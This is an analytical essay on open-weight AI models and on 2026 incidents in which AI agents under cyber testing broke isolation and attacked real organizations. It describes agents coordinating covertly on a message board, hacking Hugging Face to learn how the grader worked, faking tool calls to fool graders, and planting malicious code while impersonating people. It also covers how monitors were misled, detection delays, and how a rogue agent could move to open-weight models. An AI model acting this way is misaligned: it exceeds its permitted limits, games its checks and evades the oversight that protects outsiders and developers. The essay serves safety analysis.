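With an open-weight model, the customer downloads the parameters and needs nothing more from the developer. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and the research group Epoch AI lists it as having open weights with unrestricted use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor the model, ban users or withdraw it, and that users can remove its safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only a few of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past those refusals by asking again, so they had little need to remove its safeguards.

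The largest open models need expensive machines. The memory needed to hold a model's parameters is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's 288-gigabyte chips has 2.3 terabytes of memory, which leaves room for the text the agents are working on. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy. Renting one would cost $960 a day, assuming $5 an hour per chip, and it can run many agents at once. A bank could easily afford this, but a rogue agent would have to get the money, which Claude Opus 4.7 failed to earn in METR's test.

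Small models can run on a laptop. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, and Willison ran one from the Qwen 3.8 family on a laptop in November. Small models are much less capable than large ones, but they improve quickly. In August 2025, researchers found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

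Price is probably the main attraction for ordinary businesses. AISI found that on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

### How much use has moved

Open-weight models' share of use has grown very quickly, at least on Vercel's gateway, which passes requests from companies' programs to many AI developers. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 11% of the gateway's tokens in April and 36% in July. Their share reached 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, which warns against treating one gateway as the whole market. Mozilla's report on open-source AI estimates that open models handle about a third of use.

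Vercel's figures don't measure how many customers have moved off a provider's servers. Vercel counted four Chinese developers that serve their own open-weight models, so a customer who called DeepSeek through the gateway had changed providers but was usually still sending text to a machine that somebody else ran. A company that runs the model on its own server doesn't need a gateway, so its use wouldn't appear in the figures. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how much use is self-hosted.

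Customers still spend most of their money on closed models. In July, open-weight models received 8.6% of spending on the gateway, though this was more than double their share in June. Anthropic received 65% of spending for 30% of the tokens. A survey by the investment firm a16z, reported by The Decoder, found that more than a third of large companies preferred closed models, and that share was growing. Their reasons included a shortage of in-house experts and worries about data security, although other customers give the same worries as a reason to leave.

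The June shutdown doesn't appear to have reduced demand for Fable 5 on the gateway. Daily use returned almost exactly to its earlier level in July. Nine in ten of the teams then using the model were new to it. Many of them may not have had time to try it earlier, because Fable had been on sale for only three days before the order, though the high share of new teams might also mean that its first customers had lost confidence.

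### What a rogue agent gains when a customer leaves

Leaving the provider may simply shift responsibility for oversight to the customer. A bank that runs an open-weight model itself can read the model's full reasoning, which many customers of hosted models never see. It can also examine the model's activations and build a probe like Anthropic's. With this access, the bank could watch its agent more closely than any provider would if it had the staff, but the companies in a16z's survey were short of staff.

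A machine is more dangerous when no honest person is running it. An agent on a hosted model could rent a server and install an open-weight model there to continue its plan. This would be less risky than stealing its own weights, but the new model would be weaker and might not share the old one's aims.

How much weaker open models are depends on how long they take to catch up with closed ones. Recent estimates differ, partly because they measure different abilities. Two come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as a closed model released six months earlier.

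| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January, overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Suppose open models trail by four to seven months on long tasks too. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and the best hosted agent has a horizon of 40 hours, the best open agent would have one of 10 to 19 hours. On METR's curve, with the same slope as before, the open agent would have a 6% to 10% chance of completing the 160-hour rogue project, compared with 20% for the hosted agent. With a constant hazard rate, the open agent's chance would be at most 0.3%, compared with 6% for the hosted agent.

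Hacking tests suggest a similar difference. In one of AISI's exercises, a model attacks a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, reports that Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. The network had no defenders, so all these models would probably do worse against a well-protected company.

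Some harmful work needs much less than a month of planning. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. An agent that can do this might not need the most capable model.

For now, an agent that leaves hosted models also gives up much of the ability that would make it dangerous. On a demanding test of agents reported in Carey's *Mozilla Report*, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model 67.9%. Closed models will probably keep their lead as long as customers pay so much more for them, but open models soon reach any given level of ability that closed models have reached. If the trends hold, hosted agents will reach a 160-hour horizon in the first half of 2027, and anyone with a large enough server could run a comparable open model around the end of that year. If smaller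 models also keep catching up as fast as they did in 2025, a comparable agent might run on a home computer some months later.

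## What the incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, agents in tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked outside organizations over the internet. These agents ran on their developers' or testers' own systems, where agents should be easiest to watch and stop. The testers had switched off some of the safeguards that come with commercial products to find out how well the models could hack.

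The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating these cases as the same, because different controls failed in each. OpenAI's agents broke through the barrier between them and the internet. In Anthropic's tests the barrier was missing by mistake, and AISI had left it out on purpose.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, which gives an agent a piece of software with a specified flaw and asks it to turn the flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's August technical report, and some may be impossible. Agents given these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave each other messages in a service that supplied them with software, and they used flaws in the same service to reach the internet.

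Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on METR's behalf and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

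The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers. But they believed a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a grader.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 July to 13 July, when the company's security team cut the agents off, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. By then the agents had run code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company discovered the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. The company could tell that the attacker was a system of AI agents, but not whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging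 Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data.

Two days later, an alert warned OpenAI of unusual activity on its own systems, which the agents had also been attacking. On 20 July it found that the agents held the stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI stopped the tests. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

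OpenAI had earlier warnings. An internal team saw agents using the message board in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to the board and to the test behind it, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. When the agents' activity knocked out the software service on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the flaw they had used. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

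OpenAI has since removed the service from that research environment and is adding a second, independent layer of network isolation. It has also begun monitoring the reasoning of its most advanced models during training and tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

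### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. Agents had been asked to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests.

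- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. It did so in four separate runs, and in each it recognized that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen systems ran the program in about an hour before the library's own security software removed it. Mythos 5 then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company.
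- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it failed to abort its task. Anthropic found this case in August, while collecting transcripts for METR.

The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic discovered the attacks only afterward. It was able to contact two of the three organizations in the first group of incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

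In July, Anthropic thought the agents had arguably been reasonable to believe that everything they met was part of a simulation, but by September it had changed its mind. For its second assessment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model also usually continued its attack when rerun, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to reckless pursuit of the task and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

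Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had relied largely on one defense, the configuration of the test environment. The company paused its cybersecurity tests and built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the run and alerts a person. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now check that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved, and must tell the agent what it may attack.

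### AISI's own test

AISI had agents try to solve a challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs across seven models. It gave them internet access because a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the test, in 10 of those runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone disputed the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

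Anthropic reports that in its four incidents Claude never tried to hide its actions or coordinate with other agents. That finding is less reassuring because Mythos 5 did both on a similar kind of task in AISI's test.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. It is also checking that its tasks can be solved as intended, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution.

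### How long it took to notice

| Activity | Began | Who noticed, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board in OpenAI's training | 12 May | An OpenAI team, about 26 May | 2 weeks |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 9 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Up to 4.5 days |
| Renewed internet access at OpenAI | 8 July | OpenAI, 19 July | 11 days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April, for the earliest | Anthropic, 24 July | About 3 months |
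| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | About 7 months |
| AISI's test | 25 July | AISI, 28 July | 3 days |

The earlier calculation about a month-long rogue project assumed that people discover half of such projects every 80 hours. Hugging Face and AISI were about that fast. OpenAI was slower, and Anthropic, which had reviewed only a sample of transcripts from such tests, was far slower.

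Even a half-life of 80 hours would be too long for attacks like these. An agent that needed 34 hours would have a 74% chance of finishing before anyone discovered it, and one that needed 10 hours would have a 92% chance. Only monitoring that responds within minutes or hours would stop most of these attacks.

These agents were also easy to notice because they overloaded a server at OpenAI and, at AISI, used a network that security teams watch for. An agent trying to stay hidden would probably have avoided both, so the delays in the table may be shorter than a careful rogue agent's would be.

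### Which limits failed

Isolation failed at OpenAI, and the other two sets of tests had none. OpenAI's case is the most worrying because the company had tried to seal the environment, and the agents found another way out just after the company had repaired it.

The separation between instances failed as well. Of the 533 agents that had been on OpenAI's message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90% joined it. That is roughly what we would expect if copies of a model tend to make the same choice. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized the attack as outside their task but wanted to help their peers. Some took risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the group could learn something.

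The board also made up for other weaknesses. When an agent's run ended, its discoveries stayed on the board for others to use. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and together they reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-lived agent would probably not have reached alone. Many agents made mistakes and some crashed their own machines, but the project survived because it didn't depend on any one of them.

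Having no money or accounts slowed Mythos 5 down. It needed an email address to publish its program, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider that didn't require one. At OpenAI, the agents used passwords and keys that other people had left exposed on the internet.

### Which limits worked

Shutting down the agents worked once someone decided to do it. The OpenAI agents had taken over machines elsewhere, but the models still ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could stop them. Finding every copy of the research model took several days.

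Logs were most useful after an incident. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without the commercial providers' safeguards.

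The agents at OpenAI tampered with some of the records. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained faked tool calls. The faked calls were small, obvious tests of a method for fooling the grader, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler changes. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding.

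The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing to read the transcripts, and had to delegate most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

People outside the AI companies stopped some of the harm. The maintainer who rejected Mythos 5's code gave it the review that any stranger's contribution should get. AISI says that harm was narrowly prevented in several cases, and that this depended on human vigilance.

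### What the incidents did not test

The safeguards on commercial products were mostly off during the incidents, so the only evidence of what they would have prevented comes from the companies' later experiments. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in products. A hundredfold reduction would leave seven of 700 attackers. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents.

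Nobody read the agents' reasoning in time to stop them, although the agents at OpenAI often wrote explicitly about cheating. Monitors that read reasoning can also be misled by it. Anthropic tried its newer monitors of this kind on the incidents, and they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. Such monitors will also have less to read as models write out less of their reasoning.

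The cases provide little evidence about hidden aims. OpenAI's agents were rogue in the sense used here, since OpenAI had not authorized cheating as an end. But OpenAI had started the agents, and they were trying to pass a test. Their attempts to alter records were aimed at an automated grader, and there was little sign that they were trying to deceive people. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its cases, and no attempt by Claude to copy itself elsewhere. An agent trying to survive would have used the same access differently. During the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

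### Why the companies responded

According to the economic argument, companies will do too little about harm to outsiders. OpenAI's behavior before the attack became public fits that prediction fairly well. The alert in June didn't stop the tests, while the outage in July, which interrupted OpenAI's own research, led to repairs within two days. OpenAI gave up the research model only after the attack on Hugging Face. However, the June alert also looked less serious than the outage, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't know how significant the agents' messages were.

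Anthropic's behavior fits the prediction less well. It told organizations about attacks that they hadn't noticed and might never have traced to Claude. It may have feared a worse scandal if somebody else found the attacks first, or it may have thought that telling them was right. But it began looking for incidents two days after OpenAI's announcement, and its first account stressed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's. That account claimed, for example, that the fault lay more in the test setup than in the model, but Anthropic later withdrew this claim.

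At least one other developer, Meta, seems to have had a similar problem. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, names Meta's models alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's and mentions an investigation by Alabama. METR (2026) searched its own tests and had found no such attacks by the end of August.

Publicity therefore seems to have had much of the effect that liability would have in theory. It worked because people could connect the harm to a company. Hugging Face couldn't identify the attacker from its own evidence, but OpenAI established the link by searching its systems and finding the matching credentials. If the agents had run on an open-weight model on a rented server, no developer would have had those records or a reputation to protect.

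The companies also had selfish reasons to act, since OpenAI's agents had taken over parts of its own infrastructure. Better isolation protects both the developer and outsiders, so it is one of the easier limits for a company to pay for. AISI has no customers, yet it reacted within an hour and published its account a week later. It had also lacked monitoring designed for its tests, so commercial neglect can't fully explain the gaps.

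Outside investigation depends more on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI set the scope of the METR inquiry and could remove private information, though the investigators say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that, while drafting and editing the report, they considered whether it might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated.

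Commercial demand may also have helped cause the incidents. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and collaborate with other agents, both of which customers want. During one training run, the model increasingly probed systems outside its task, and its unauthorized messages to other agents became more serious. OpenAI thinks the model probably learned to send these messages by generalizing from training in legitimate teamwork. The research model was never meant for sale, but OpenAI regards persistence as crucial for complex work.

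Anthropic had a related problem. By the spring it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. It paused other changes to the tasks for about a month while it made repairs, and flagged more than 10% as faulty. To test the effect of such tasks, it later trained a model on 80 that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model attacked the systems of its developer and other companies. Anthropic's current models do better, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, compared with 80% for Mythos 5.
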